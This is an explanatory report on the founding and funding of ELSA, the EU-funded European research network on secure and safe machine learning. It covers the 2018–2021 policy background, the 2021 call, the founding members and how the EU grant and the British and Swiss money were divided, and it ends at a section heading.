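# The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA): how it was founded and funded

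## Why the EU began to fund networks of AI research centres, 2018 to 2021

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a network of European universities, research institutes and companies that works on the safety and security of machine learning, which is AI that learns from data. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinates it under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. ELSA started on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members and a three-year grant, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, later extended to 31 August 2026 (Engel, 2025, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*). Its researchers study how to make AI systems robust, protect the privacy of data and keep people in control of the systems they use. ELSA began with about €10 million of public money, about three quarters of it from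 the EU and the rest from the United Kingdom and Switzerland (ELLIS, 2022, *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*).

### How EU research money reaches a laboratory

The EU funds research through framework programmes, each of which sets aims, a budget and rules for several years. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020, and its successor, Horizon Europe, covers 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe groups much of its research by subject into clusters, and Cluster 4 covers digital technology, industry and space. For each cluster, the Commission issues a work programme that lists upcoming calls for proposals. Each call contains several topics, which are separate competitions with their own texts, budgets and deadlines. ELSA's topic had the code HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-03, where "CL4" is the cluster, "2021" the year, "HUMAN-01" the call and "03" the topic.

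Universities, institutes and firms that want funding form a consortium and submit a proposal. Independent experts assess the proposals against the criteria in the call, and the Commission chooses which to fund. The European Court of Auditors (2009) described much the same steps for the 2002 to 2006 programme in *‘Networks of Excellence’ and ‘Integrated Projects’ in Community research policy*. Before any money is paid, the winning consortium and the Commission must prepare and sign a grant agreement, the contract that sets out the work and the payments.

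The wording of a topic therefore matters a great deal, because a consortium can only bid for work that a topic covers. The main exception is the European Research Council, which funds ideas that scientists choose themselves, but its grants are not meant to link whole laboratories.

The EU introduced networks of excellence in 2002 with the aim of a "substantial and lasting integration" of the partners' research. Members stay at their own institutions, which pay their salaries. They exchange PhD students and staff, hold workshops and summer schools, set up virtual laboratories and share out money for small joint projects. Unlike a new institute, a network needs no site, host government or permanent staff, and it can begin work once the partners have signed. But when the grant runs out, nothing obliges the partners to keep working together.

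The EU had already tried the format on a large scale. It funded 167 networks with €1.2 billion between 2002 and 2006, Agence Europe reported in *Court of Auditors believes networks of excellence have not hit the spot* (2009). That is about €7 million each. The European Court of Auditors found that the partners collaborated well but often did not integrate their research in a way that could sustain itself. It told the Commission to consider whether the format had realistic objectives and any significant advantage over ordinary joint projects. Despite these doubts, the Commission chose the format for AI ten years later.

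### The policy papers of 2018

The EU's strategy for AI dates from 25 April 2018, when the European Commission published the policy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). Two weeks earlier, 24 member states and Norway had signed a declaration agreeing to work together on AI. The Commission was mainly worried about a lack of investment. Private investment in AI in 2016 was between €2.4 and €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5 to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. Europe looked much stronger in research, with 32 of the 100 most-cited institutions in AI research, compared with 30 in the US and 15 in China.

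The Commission responded by raising its AI spending under Horizon 2020 to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, an increase of around 70%. It set a target of more than €20 billion a year in combined public and private investment over the following decade. It said little about research centres, promising only to support and strengthen them and help them collaborate.

The Commission set a budget for that promise in December 2018. It had drawn up the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with the member states, Norway and Switzerland over several meetings between June and November. The actions are listed in an annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), where the Commission argued that Europe had many leading research centres but needed "tighter networks" of them to reach critical mass,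 meaning enough people and resources on one problem to compete with the best elsewhere. It planned to spend €50 million on such networks in 2020. Member states were to map their national centres in 2019, but they had little guidance on which centres to include, because the annex defines an AI excellence centre as a research centre "with a strong expertise in AI".

Networks of research centres were a small item in the Commission's plan. The €50 million for them was about 3% of the €1.5 billion that the Commission was putting into AI over those three years. In the same annex, the Commission envisaged around €1.5 billion after 2020 for sites where companies could test AI products.

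The Commission had been complaining of fragmented research across all fields since at least 2002, long before its AI strategy, and networks of excellence were its remedy then too. For AI, it added that work was being duplicated. *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the Commission's text for the first competition, says that European efforts "are scattered" and that researchers should stop working in isolation on "fragmented and duplicated efforts", but it gives no figure or example of the duplication. The numbers in the April 2018 paper show a somewhat different problem, which is that Europe was strong in research but weak in private investment. A network of academic centres can help to raise private investment only indirectly.

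### A competition for four networks

The European Commission opened the competition, ICT-48-2020, on 11 July 2019 under Horizon 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU mobilises €50 million for research on artificial intelligence* (2019). It wanted up to four networks at about €12 million each and one coordinating project at about €2 million, for a total of €50 million. The four network grants were research and innovation actions, which pay for research. The coordinating project was a coordination and support action, for shared events, exchange of good practice and contact with industry.

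Leading AI scientists were to drive each network, and industrial research teams were to take part. The partners had to agree on a common research agenda, demonstrate their progress on practical use cases and run PhD programmes with industry, partly to keep young researchers in Europe. They could pass on up to 20% of the EU money to outside organisations. They also had to put their tools on the AI-on-demand platform, an EU-funded website for sharing AI resources. Each network was to become a "virtual center of excellence" in its field, providing some of what an institute offers without the Commission having to found one.

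Applicants could choose among four fields: the foundations of AI and methods for trusted AI; intelligent robots; perception and interaction with humans; and AI hardware, including computing on devices close to the user. Safety was one of several topics listed under trusted AI, along with explainability, lack of bias, reliability and verifiability.

### One centre or many: CLAIRE and ELLIS

Before the results came out, the European Commission raised its ambitions. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published on 19 February, said that Europe could not continue with a fragmented landscape in which no centre was large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. It said Europe needed "a lighthouse centre of research, innovation and expertise" to coordinate the others and attract talent and investment. This is where the "lighthouse" in ELSA's name comes from. The same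 passage also called for more networks between the existing centres, and it did not specify how large the lighthouse would be, where it would be located or who would fund it, so it could be read as proposing either a building or a network.

Two groups of researchers had been working on rival proposals since 2018. One of them, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), wanted a Europe-wide network with a central hub for up to 800 researchers, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Holger Hoos, a machine learning professor and one of CLAIRE's founders, explained the plan in Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). He argued that competing with a company like Google sometimes requires having the right people in one place.

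The other group, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), wanted a network. Nuria Oliver, an ELLIS board member, pointed to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has several sites across the continent and later became a founding member of ELSA. Daniela Diaconu, the scientific coordinator of ELLIS, thought the label of AI now covered too many different needs for any single organisation to meet. Max Welling, a co-founder of ELLIS, called machine learning and AI "a very distributed endeavour" in Research Professional News' *Flagship AI lab would be a waste, researcher says* (2020).

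Where to put a hub was also an awkward question. Times Higher Education noted that member states might fear it would undercut their own AI strategies. Hoos's answer was that the hub would employ support staff and run computers, but have no permanent academics. Leading scholars would keep their posts at home and spend part of their time at the hub in return for sizeable grants. This plan meets the fear of a brain drain to the host country reasonably well, but it supports the argument about critical mass less well, since visiting scholars concentrate talent less than a permanent staff would.

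The two groups also disagreed about what AI research is. In its vision document, CLAIRE insisted on "all of AI", a broad range of methods that includes machine learning. ELLIS brought together researchers in machine learning and neighbouring fields because it believed that machine learning had set off the current revolution in AI and was changing every other branch. CLAIRE was therefore broader, with more than 350 research groups and institutions in 34 countries by early 2020, while ELLIS presented itself as a selection of the best.

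ELLIS organised its members around three pillars. Research programmes link scientists at different institutions who work on the same theme, such as robotics, computer vision or health. Local units gather researchers at one site, so they meet in person as well as online. A PhD and postdoc programme trains young scientists and gives them mentors from across the network. ELSA later took over all three pillars, as ELLIS noted when it announced the new network.

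### What the first competition paid for

The results came in March 2020. DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, a press release, covers four of the five winners, and Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe’s AI excellence* the fifth, ELISE:

- TAILOR, led from Linköping University in Sweden, worked on the foundations of trustworthy AI, and in particular on combining learning, reasoning and optimisation.
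- HumanE-AI-Net, led from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), worked on AI that enhances human intelligence instead of replacing it.
- AI4Media, led from the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece, worked on AI for the media and its effects on society and democracy.
- ELISE, led from Aalto University in Finland, worked on machine learning as the core of modern AI.
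- VISION, led by Hoos from Leiden University in the Netherlands, coordinated the four networks.

Both camps could claim success. Members of CLAIRE led four of the five projects, including the one responsible for coordinating the others. ELLIS had initiated ELISE, which received €12 million and, according to Aalto University, the top scores in the round. Through ELISE, ELLIS could pay for its structure with EU money. AI4Europe's *Europe's Network of AI Excellence Centres* states that ELISE was to run a PhD and postdoc programme, a fellows programme and a series of workshops. The camps also overlapped, as HumanE-AI-Net included members of ELLIS.

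CLAIRE saw the €50 million as preparation for much greater investment, which Europe would need to keep up with the United States, China and Canada, according to Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”*. On its page *Networks of Excellence*, the European Commission credits the first generation of networks with close to 4,000 publications, a shared doctoral academy and practical tools such as a service that detects deepfakes. These outputs do not show whether the partners' research stays integrated once the grant ends, a question the auditors had raised in 2009.

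### The gap that remained in 2021

In its response to the white paper, CLAIRE again argued for its hub, a lighthouse centre modelled on CERN, as AIhub reported in *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020). But when the European Commission reviewed the coordinated plan in April 2021, it described the lighthouse as an alliance of research organisations, which it would build from existing and new networks of excellence. It called this a "distributed European AI lighthouse", which was the form ELLIS had wanted.

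Cost may be enough to explain why the Commission funded networks rather than a hub. At an assumed €100,000 a year per researcher, a hub for 800 people would need €80 million a year, excluding computers. The Commission had allocated €50 million to all five projects over three to four years.

In the same review the Commission announced further networks for 2021 and 2022, in areas "not yet covered by the existing networks", and linked them to the development of safer and more secure AI. It did not list the missing areas in that passage, but they can largely be inferred from the subjects of the first four networks. Judging by the projects' own descriptions, none of the four focused mainly on how attackers can fool a machine learning system, how to keep training data private, or how to engineer a system so that it fails safely. TAILOR came closest, with its work on trustworthy AI. The partners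 in ELISE promised to be aware of data safety and security while they worked on machine learning in general. Robotics and AI hardware also lacked a dedicated network, although applicants could have chosen either subject, and robotics later got one.

In 2021 the European Commission opened a separate funding topic for safety and security, called *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*. The Commission asked for a network in which AI researchers would work with safety engineers and cybersecurity specialists.

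## The 2021 call for a network on safe and secure AI, and the proposal that won

The European Commission opened the topic for proposals on 22 June 2021 and closed it on 21 October. Applicants submitted a full proposal in a single stage, with no preliminary outline. The Commission budgeted €9 million and expected to fund one network. Applicants in the first competition had chosen among four fields, but this time the Commission chose the field.

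The €9 million was an estimate, and ELSA's EU grant came to less. The European Commission also accepted proposals for other amounts under neighbouring topics in the same call. In 2021, it sought one other network of excellence under Horizon Europe, for robotics, through a separate call. CORDIS, the Commission's database of EU research projects, lists the two topics together as Horizon Europe's first for networks of excellence.

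### Safety and security by design

The Commission wanted AI that is safe and secure "by design". In engineering, this means that developers deal with accidents and attacks while they are building a system, instead of adding protection afterwards. The network had to cover at least three research subjects:

- technical robustness and safety, including ways to test how resilient a system is and standard ways to put a number on its robustness;
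- techniques and infrastructures that preserve privacy;
- human agency and oversight, including explanations that people can read and use to detect, prevent, mitigate and recover from harm.

These subjects closely match the first three of seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), lists all seven. Fairness comes later on that list, and the Commission gave it a separate topic in the same call, on gender, race and other biases.

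The Commission used "safety" in the engineering sense, meaning that AI, like a car or a medical device, must not injure anyone. It did not mention the risk of people losing control of highly capable AI, which is what many researchers elsewhere mean by AI safety.

Much of the remaining text repeats that of the first competition, including the leading scientists, common research agenda and virtual centre of excellence. Applicants had to include a roadmap with targets and show progress by testing their methods on datasets or use cases from particular applications. They also had to set aside tasks for working with the four networks of 2020 and with the EU's public-private partnership on AI, data and robotics.

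The Commission also asked for computing capacity, support engineers, help for spin-off companies, contributions to standards and certification, and measures against gender and regional gaps. These demands were extensive for €9 million in funding. The Commission did not rank them, so applicants had considerable freedom to decide where to put their effort.

The call set a target for how far the research should get, using technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 defined in Horizon Europe's *Work Programme 2021-2022 General Annexes*. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 2 they have formulated a concept. Level 3 is an experimental proof of concept, level 4 is validation in a laboratory, and level 5 is validation in a relevant environment, such as an industrial one. Levels 6 to 9 run from a demonstration in a relevant environment to a system proven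 in actual operation.

Work under ELSA's topic had to start at levels 2 to 3 and reach 4 to 5. For example, a method that protects a car's camera software against doctored road signs might begin as an idea supported by one successful experiment. By the end of the project, it would have to work in the laboratory or in a test that resembles real traffic, but it would not have to be sold in cars. The European Commission aimed one level higher, at 5 to 6, for the topics on disinformation and bias. The scale suits devices and software better than mathematical proofs or research on how institutions should oversee AI, both of which were part of ELSA's plans.

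### Two proposals

The European Commission received two proposals for the topic. The whole call had 24 topics, which together drew 206 proposals for €206 million, or €1 million for each proposal. On that measure ELSA's topic was far less crowded than others on related subjects:

| Topic | Budget | Proposals | Budget per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on safe and secure AI (01-03) | €9 million | 2 | €4.5 million |
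| Trust and data sovereignty on the internet (01-04) | €12 million | 7 | €1.7 million |
| Robustness, energy efficiency and transparency of AI (01-01) | €36 million | 38 | €0.9 million |
| AI to fight disinformation (01-27) | €13 million | 22 | €0.6 million |
| Gender, race and other biases in AI (01-24) | €10 million | 24 | €0.4 million |

ELSA's topic received the fewest proposals of any that paid for research or innovation. Six other topics received only one or two, but they were all coordination and support actions, which pay for things like advice to applicants and exchange programmes.

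The format of the network call probably put people off more than its subject did. Topic 01-01 covered verifiable robustness, which overlaps with the first of ELSA's three subjects, and 38 consortia applied for it. For the network, a consortium had to bring together leading centres from across Europe to enter a competition with one winner. Having a single winner cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commission also planned for one grant of about €12 million in topic 01-04, and seven consortia applied there.

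A more likely reason is that much of the field was already organised through ELLIS and CLAIRE. The two had spent three years recruiting Europe's AI laboratories, and a group outside both would have struggled to assemble a credible network in four months. Researchers who might have competed for an ordinary grant had good reason to join the same bid.

It is also unclear how much competition ELSA faced. Every proposal had to pass a quality threshold, however few rivals it had. By 30 March 2022, when the Commission announced that the evaluation was complete, 137 of the 206 proposals had passed. Together they requested €673 million, more than three times the budget. The Commission rejected 13 others as inadmissible or ineligible, and the remaining 56 fell below the threshold.

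The Commission published these totals for the whole call, without giving ELSA's score, naming the losing proposal or saying whether it had passed. Since a third of all proposals failed at some stage, ELSA may have been the only fundable proposal in its topic, but it could just as well have beaten a strong rival.

### What ELSA proposed

The applicants closely followed the Commission's text. According to the project's objective on CORDIS, ELSA would have three research programmes, named almost word for word after the call's three subjects. The aim to "detect, prevent and mitigate threats and enable recovery from harm" is also a light rewording of the call. This is normal when evaluators check proposals against a published text, so the programme names are weak evidence of what the researchers themselves thought most important.

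Their own choices are easier to see one level down. For each subject the applicants named a "grand challenge", a harder and more specific problem, and they picked six use cases on which to test their methods. ELSA later divided the use cases among the challenges, with robotics under two of them:

| Subject in the call | Grand challenge in the proposal | Use cases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness guarantees and certification | Autonomous driving, cybersecurity |
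| Privacy-preserving techniques and infrastructures | Private and robust collaborative learning at scale | Health, robotics, document intelligence |
| Human agency and oversight | Human-in-the-loop decision making, with governance that ensures meaningful oversight | Robotics, multimedia |

ELSA's main scientific choice was to seek "guarantees", which meant proofs where possible. The Commission had asked for ways to evaluate and quantify robustness, and extensive testing could have met that request. With a certified classifier, for example, researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the result. ELSA wanted proofs because, as ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* explains, defences that rely only on rules of thumb lead to an arms race in which attackers break each defence and researchers patch it.

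ELSA acknowledged the limits of this approach. A proof holds only for the kind of attacker the researchers have assumed, and making a system more robust or private usually makes it less accurate. Where requiring a proof would reduce performance too much, the fallback is systematic testing, although testing cannot cover every traffic situation a driverless car might meet.

The second challenge concerns organisations, such as hospitals, that want to train a model together without pooling their data. The finished model may leak details about individual patients, and a dishonest participant may sabotage the training. Researchers can guard against leaks with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can reveal about any one person. They can also use training methods that still work when a certain number of participants misbehave.

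For the third challenge, computer scientists would make models easier to interpret, and legal scholars would study which institutions and rules give people real control over them. ELSA held that oversight does little good if the people in charge cannot understand why a system produced a particular output.

The Commission took AI "in the broad sense", including data and robotics, but ELLIS announced that ELSA would focus on machine learning, especially deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data. It reasoned that most modern AI applications rely on these methods. This focus reflected ELLIS's view of AI, and a consortium with CLAIRE's broader outlook might well have answered the same call with more work on logic and reasoning.

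Building on ELLIS also helped with the Commission's organisational demands. The applicants adopted its three pillars, and on CORDIS they described a network of over 100 organisations and more than 337 fellows and scholars, who together held 113 European Research Council grants. Those figures cover all of ELLIS, and the ELSA consortium was much smaller. But it could offer the Commission a network that was already running, and ELISE linked it directly to the first round.

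The project's structure followed the same plan. CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, a summary of the first 18 months, describes one work package for each of the three subjects and a fourth for the use cases. The fourth team built a shared website for benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare methods on the same data. The site has been running since June 2023 and has datasets and metrics for all six use cases. An "Innovation Lab" handles links with industry.

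ELSA published its own research agenda in 2023 and drew up a joint agenda with the other networks of excellence, according to *Successful year for ELSA network*, Theobald's (2024) report for CISPA. So the consortium delivered the agendas, the benchmarks and the ties to earlier networks fairly quickly. It is harder to judge whether its methods were on course for readiness levels 4 to 5, because the summary gives no levels.

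The Commission decided that there would be a network, what it would study and roughly what it could spend, while the applicants decided who would belong to it, which problems to work on first and what kind of evidence to aim for. ELSA was therefore only partly right when it wrote in its agenda that the EU had "tasked" the consortium with building a network.

### From the evaluation to the start

When the European Commission announced the results in March 2022, it expected to sign the first grant agreements by June. ELSA's agreement is number 101070617, according to *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, an entry in Research.fi, Finland's public database of research funding. ELLIS announced the project on 1 August 2022, and work began on 1 September, a little over ten months after the deadline. The University of Oxford's *ELSA* gives 31 August 2025 as the original end date.

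OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the project started and more than a year after the applicants had written their proposal. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, do not appear in the project's stated objective. But the Commission's list of subjects was open-ended, so the researchers could adapt, and they devoted a chapter of the 2023 agenda to language models and chatbots. According to the CORDIS summary, the privacy team added work on foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and on artificial data that can be used in place of private records.

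### The founding members

CISPA, the coordinator, is a public cybersecurity research centre in Germany's Helmholtz Association. It also belongs to the ELLIS unit in Saarbrücken. Its ties to both AI researchers and security specialists made it a natural leader for a network in which the two groups had to work together.

Mario Fritz, who leads ELSA, is on CISPA's faculty and works on the same overlap. Theobald reported that in spring 2023 Fritz's team, working with CISPA colleague Thorsten Holz and the company sequire technology, found weaknesses that let attackers manipulate large language models. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security followed up with a position paper on the risks of such models.

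The 26 founding members were 12 universities, 8 research institutes or similar bodies, and 6 companies:

| Country | Universities | Research institutes and similar bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Cagliari, Genoa, Milan, Modena and Reggio Emilia, Polytechnic of Turin | Italian Institute of Technology, National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics | Leonardo, Pluribus One |
| United Kingdom | Birmingham, Lancaster, Oxford | Alan Turing Institute | |
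| Germany | | CISPA, European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Max Planck Society | |
| France | | Inria | Valeo.ai, Yooz |
| Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich | | NVIDIA |
| Spain | | Computer Vision Center | PAL Robotics |
| Finland | Helsinki | | |
| Sweden | KTH | | |

Most of the companies fit a use case. Valeo.ai is the AI laboratory of a French car parts maker, PAL Robotics builds robots in Barcelona, Yooz sells invoice-processing software, and Pluribus One is a cybersecurity firm. Leonardo, an aerospace and defence group, and the Swiss branch of the chip maker NVIDIA are much larger. Some members had close ties to each other. Battista Biggio, for instance, teaches at the University of Cagliari and co-founded Pluribus One.

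In August 2021, halfway through the application period, the Commission changed its submission system so that affiliated entities and associated partners could take part. Eleven of ELSA's 26 members joined in one of these two ways. Four Italian universities were affiliated entities, and the seven British and Swiss members were associated partners and could not receive money from the EU grant.

Italy had nine members, three times as many as Germany. The founders came from eight countries, only six of them in the EU, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Expands*. None was from a country that had joined the EU since 2004, even though the Commission had asked for "particular emphasis" on closing gaps between member states.

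## Who paid for ELSA: the EU grant and the British and Swiss money

ELLIS announced in August 2022 that ELSA had €10 million in funding, with around €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million in British and Swiss money. The EU grant was €7,434,058.75, which makes the total about €9.9 million. The grant went to 19 of the 26 founding members, and the other seven relied on the British and Swiss money.

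The €2.5 million is less certain than the EU grant amount. It is a round figure for separate national awards, and ELLIS did not say how much came from each country.

The EU grant was also about €1.57 million less than the €9 million the Commission had budgeted for the topic. The reason for the difference is not in the Commission's published call and project records.

### How 19 members shared the EU grant

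Research.fi gives the original amount for each recipient:

| Recipient | Country | EU money | Share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPA (coordinator) | Germany | €3,430,875 | 46.2% |
| Computer Vision Center | Spain | €532,291 | 7.2% |
| European Molecular Biology Laboratory | Germany | €415,000 | 5.6% |
| University of Helsinki | Finland | €340,012.50 | 4.6% |
| Valeo | France | €336,250 | 4.5% |
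| National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics | Italy | €312,500 | 4.2% |
| Inria | France | €268,750 | 3.6% |
| Italian Institute of Technology | Italy | €231,750 | 3.1% |
| Max Planck Society | Germany | €231,250 | 3.1% |
| University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | Italy | €217,260 | 2.9% |
| KTH | Sweden | €209,500 | 2.8% |
| Leonardo | Italy | €158,620 | 2.1% |
| University of Cagliari (affiliated entity) | Italy | €143,750 | 1.9% |
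| University of Genoa (affiliated entity) | Italy | €143,750 | 1.9% |
| University of Milan (affiliated entity) | Italy | €143,750 | 1.9% |
| PAL Robotics | Spain | €87,500 | 1.2% |
| Pluribus One | Italy | €81,250 | 1.1% |
| Polytechnic of Turin (affiliated entity) | Italy | €75,000 | 1.0% |
| Yooz | France | €75,000 | 1.0% |

These amounts add up to €7,434,058.50, which matches the grant apart from rounding.

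CORDIS defines affiliated entities as organisations that have a legal link to a participant and do part of the work without signing the grant agreement. The four Italian universities are probably affiliated with the National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics, which Italian universities formed. The consortium and the four universities together had €818,750, or 11% of the grant, more than any other member except CISPA.

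By country, the money divides as follows:

| Country | Recipients | EU money | Share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | €4,077,125 | 55% |
| Italy | 9 | €1,507,630 | 20% |
| France | 3 | €680,000 | 9% |
| Spain | 2 | €619,791 | 8% |
| Finland | 1 | €340,012.50 | 5% |
| Sweden | 1 | €209,500 | 3% |

Most of Germany's large share is CISPA's. Without CISPA, Italy would have the largest share, at 38% of the rest, and Germany would have 16%. The German total also includes the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an international organisation headquartered in Heidelberg.

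The 18 recipients other than CISPA received an average of €222,000 each, or about €74,000 a year over the original three years. If a researcher costs €100,000 a year, that is less than one full-time post per member. The Polytechnic of Turin and Yooz each received €25,000 a year. For most members, the grant supplemented research they were already doing with other money, as is intended in a network of excellence. The grant therefore cannot have paid for all the research that ELSA counts as its own.

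The five companies in the table received €738,620 between them, about 10% of the grant, and Valeo had almost half of that.

### Two competitions for small companies

Some of the EU money was meant for organisations outside the consortium. The European Commission allowed ELSA to spend up to 20% of its EU contribution, or about €1.49 million, on small grants to these organisations, known as cascade funding. Each could receive at most €60,000 over the whole project, so the full amount was enough for 24 grants of the maximum size.

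ELSA held two competitions of this kind, called Industry Calls, for start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies. Winners received €60,000 and worked with ELSA's researchers for six months on a method, a software tool or a benchmark. In the first call, which closed on 31 May 2023, ELSA planned to support six companies, according to Lancaster University's *ELSA Industry Call*.

Accounts of the first call's outcome differ. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, ELSA's summary of its first 18 months on CORDIS, reports that six companies had been selected from 81 applications by the end of February 2024. But CISPA's *The winners of the first ELSA Industry Call have been announced* (2024), from July of that year, names five companies and reports more than 200 applications.

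The second call closed on 15 September 2024, according to *ELSA is funding innovative industry projects on secure and safe AI* (2024), a notice on idw, a German science news service. A later idw notice, *Winners announced*, lists seven winners.

Engel reported twelve companies in June 2025, which matches five plus seven, so the figure of six seems inconsistent with the others. The simplest explanation is that one of the six companies dropped out before the public announcement, although neither CISPA nor CORDIS mentions this. The gap between 81 and more than 200 applications is harder to explain. Perhaps only 81 met the formal conditions, but that is a guess. On either count, the companies had far more competition for €60,000 than ELSA, which had one rival for its €7.4 million.

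In April 2026, Plamen Angelov, the Lancaster professor who leads ELSA's work on human oversight, still counted two Industry Calls in slides for an event on AI, data and robotics. The twelve companies received €60,000 each, or €720,000 in total, which is just under 10% of the EU grant and about half of what the Commission allowed.

Most of the first five winners worked on problems close to ELSA's own:

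- Sarus, from France, sells software that applies differential privacy to companies' sensitive data.
- Oasys Now, from the Netherlands, develops ways to use health data in clinical research while protecting patients' privacy.
- QuantPi, from Saarbrücken, tests AI systems for risks and planned to work on detecting malware.
- OttCT, from North Macedonia, scans the social media posts of cryptocurrency companies for signs of fraud. It wanted help against poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from.
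- Algomo, from the United Kingdom, makes customer service chatbots.

The link is less clear for the second group. Four of the seven companies work in health (Kiin AI, Starlab Neuroscience, Trace Labs and Vivid Mind Health), two in construction (LightMirror and ReqCon) and one in field robotics (Vertliner). Construction was not one of ELSA's six use cases, even though ELSA had said the call would focus on those use cases. The announcement gives each company's industry but not its project, so it is hard to tell how much work on safety or security the €420,000 bought.

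The second call partly filled the geographical gap among the founding members. LightMirror is from Lithuania, Trace Labs from Slovenia and Vivid Mind Health from Poland, all countries that joined the EU in 2004. Together they received €180,000, or 2.4% of the EU grant.

### How much of CISPA's share was for CISPA

The Industry Calls also help explain why CISPA's share was so large. The twelve companies are not among the 19 recipients, whose shares add up to the whole grant, so the companies' €720,000 must have come out of the members' shares. CISPA probably held most or all of this money, because it coordinated the project and was the only member whose share was at least that large.

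If CISPA held all the cascade funding, about €2.7 million remained for its research, its management of the project and any other shared costs. That is 36% of the grant and five times the share of the Computer Vision Center, the next largest recipient. Even if CISPA had set aside the full €1.49 million that the Commission allowed, it would have kept over €1.9 million. Cascade funding therefore accounts for some, but not most, of CISPA's lead over the other members.

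Travel was another shared cost. The ELSA Mobility Fund paid for research visits by PhD students, postdocs and experienced researchers. Orvalho (2025), in *ELSA Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!*, describes one award, for a stay with the computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska from October to December 2025. The two planned to work on automatically verifying the behaviour of robots that use large language models. Young researchers could also apply for an ELSA grant to attend a 2024 doctoral symposium in Paris, according to EDS24's *EDS Mobility Grants*.

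No figure is readily available for the fund's total size or for how much of it came from CISPA's share. It is unclear whether ELSA counted the travel grants towards the 20% limit. If it did, about €770,000 was left for them after the Industry Calls. ELLIS's *Mobility Programs* now lists the ELSA grant among its concluded projects.

### Why the United Kingdom paid for its own members

A country outside the EU can join Horizon Europe through association, which means it pays into the programme and its researchers can receive EU grants. Neither the United Kingdom nor Switzerland had this status when ELSA applied in October 2021 or when it started work in September 2022. ELSA's seven British and Swiss members therefore took part as "associated partners", a confusing name because their countries were not associated with the programme.

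The two countries had reached this position in different ways. The United Kingdom expected to be associated. It had agreed on this with the EU in 2020 as part of the post-Brexit trade deal, but the two sides had not completed the arrangement. In the meantime, British researchers could apply for EU money as "Associated Candidates", according to a government statement published by the UK Parliament. They could not sign a grant agreement until the UK was associated.

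The British government intervened on 29 November 2021, Science|Business reported. In a public letter the next day, the science minister George Freeman blamed "persistent delays from the EU" and promised to fund British winners in the first wave of competitions. The money would come through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. *Horizon Europe Guarantee Announcement for the UK's R&D Sector* (Freeman, 2021) called the guarantee a short-term measure. It eventually covered Horizon Europe competitions from 2021 to 2023, and UKRI committed more than £2 billion to over 4,000 grants, according to UKRI's *UK celebrates £2 billion milestone in Horizon Europe guarantee funding*.

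The announcement of the guarantee came more than five weeks after the deadline for ELSA's topic, so ELSA's four British members had joined the proposal without a promise that anyone would pay them if Britain's association with Horizon Europe failed. The Innovation Funding Service's *Horizon Europe Guarantee* shows that they could not apply for the guarantee until May 2022.

According to UKRI's *Apply for Horizon Europe guarantee funding*, an organisation qualified only if the original proposal listed it as a beneficiary, meaning a member that would receive EU money, and assigned it a budget. In a project with several members, the coordinator and the Commission also had to sign the grant agreement first.

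These rules suggest that ELSA's original proposal included British budgets that the EU never paid. It is unclear whether this explains the gap between the €9 million budget and the final grant.

The University of Oxford, a founding member, could receive no EU money through ELSA, but the rules for the Industry Calls were more generous to British applicants. CISPA promised EU funding to all five winners of the first call, including Algomo, a British chatbot company that could receive €60,000.

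### Why Switzerland did the same

Switzerland's members had less reason to hope for EU money. On 26 May 2021, the Swiss government ended seven years of negotiations with the EU on a general agreement about their relations. When the Commission opened the first Horizon Europe competitions the following month, its provisional list of 18 eligible non-EU countries included the United Kingdom but not Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president*. In July the Commission confirmed that it would treat Switzerland as a "non-associated third country". Swissinfo's *EU confirms Swiss ‘third country’ status for research projects* reported that Swiss researchers could still join many projects, but Swiss authorities had to fund their participation.

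EPFL, ETH Zurich and NVIDIA's Swiss branch therefore knew three months before ELSA's deadline that they could not count on the EU grant. Switzerland's State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) funded them. It pays Swiss members of EU projects directly, on the same terms as if Switzerland were associated. The Swiss government set aside 2.6 billion francs for these payments and similar measures for 2021 to 2024, according to SERI's *Horizon package 2021–2027*.

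SERI mostly follows the EU's rules on costs and reporting, but adds some of its own. It limits the salaries it will cover at companies, and it generally covers only costs incurred in Switzerland. It pays in three instalments of 50%, 30% and 20%. SERI's *Swiss participation in the Horizon package 2021–2027* (2025) confirms that associated partners do not sign the grant agreement.

### What the seven members received

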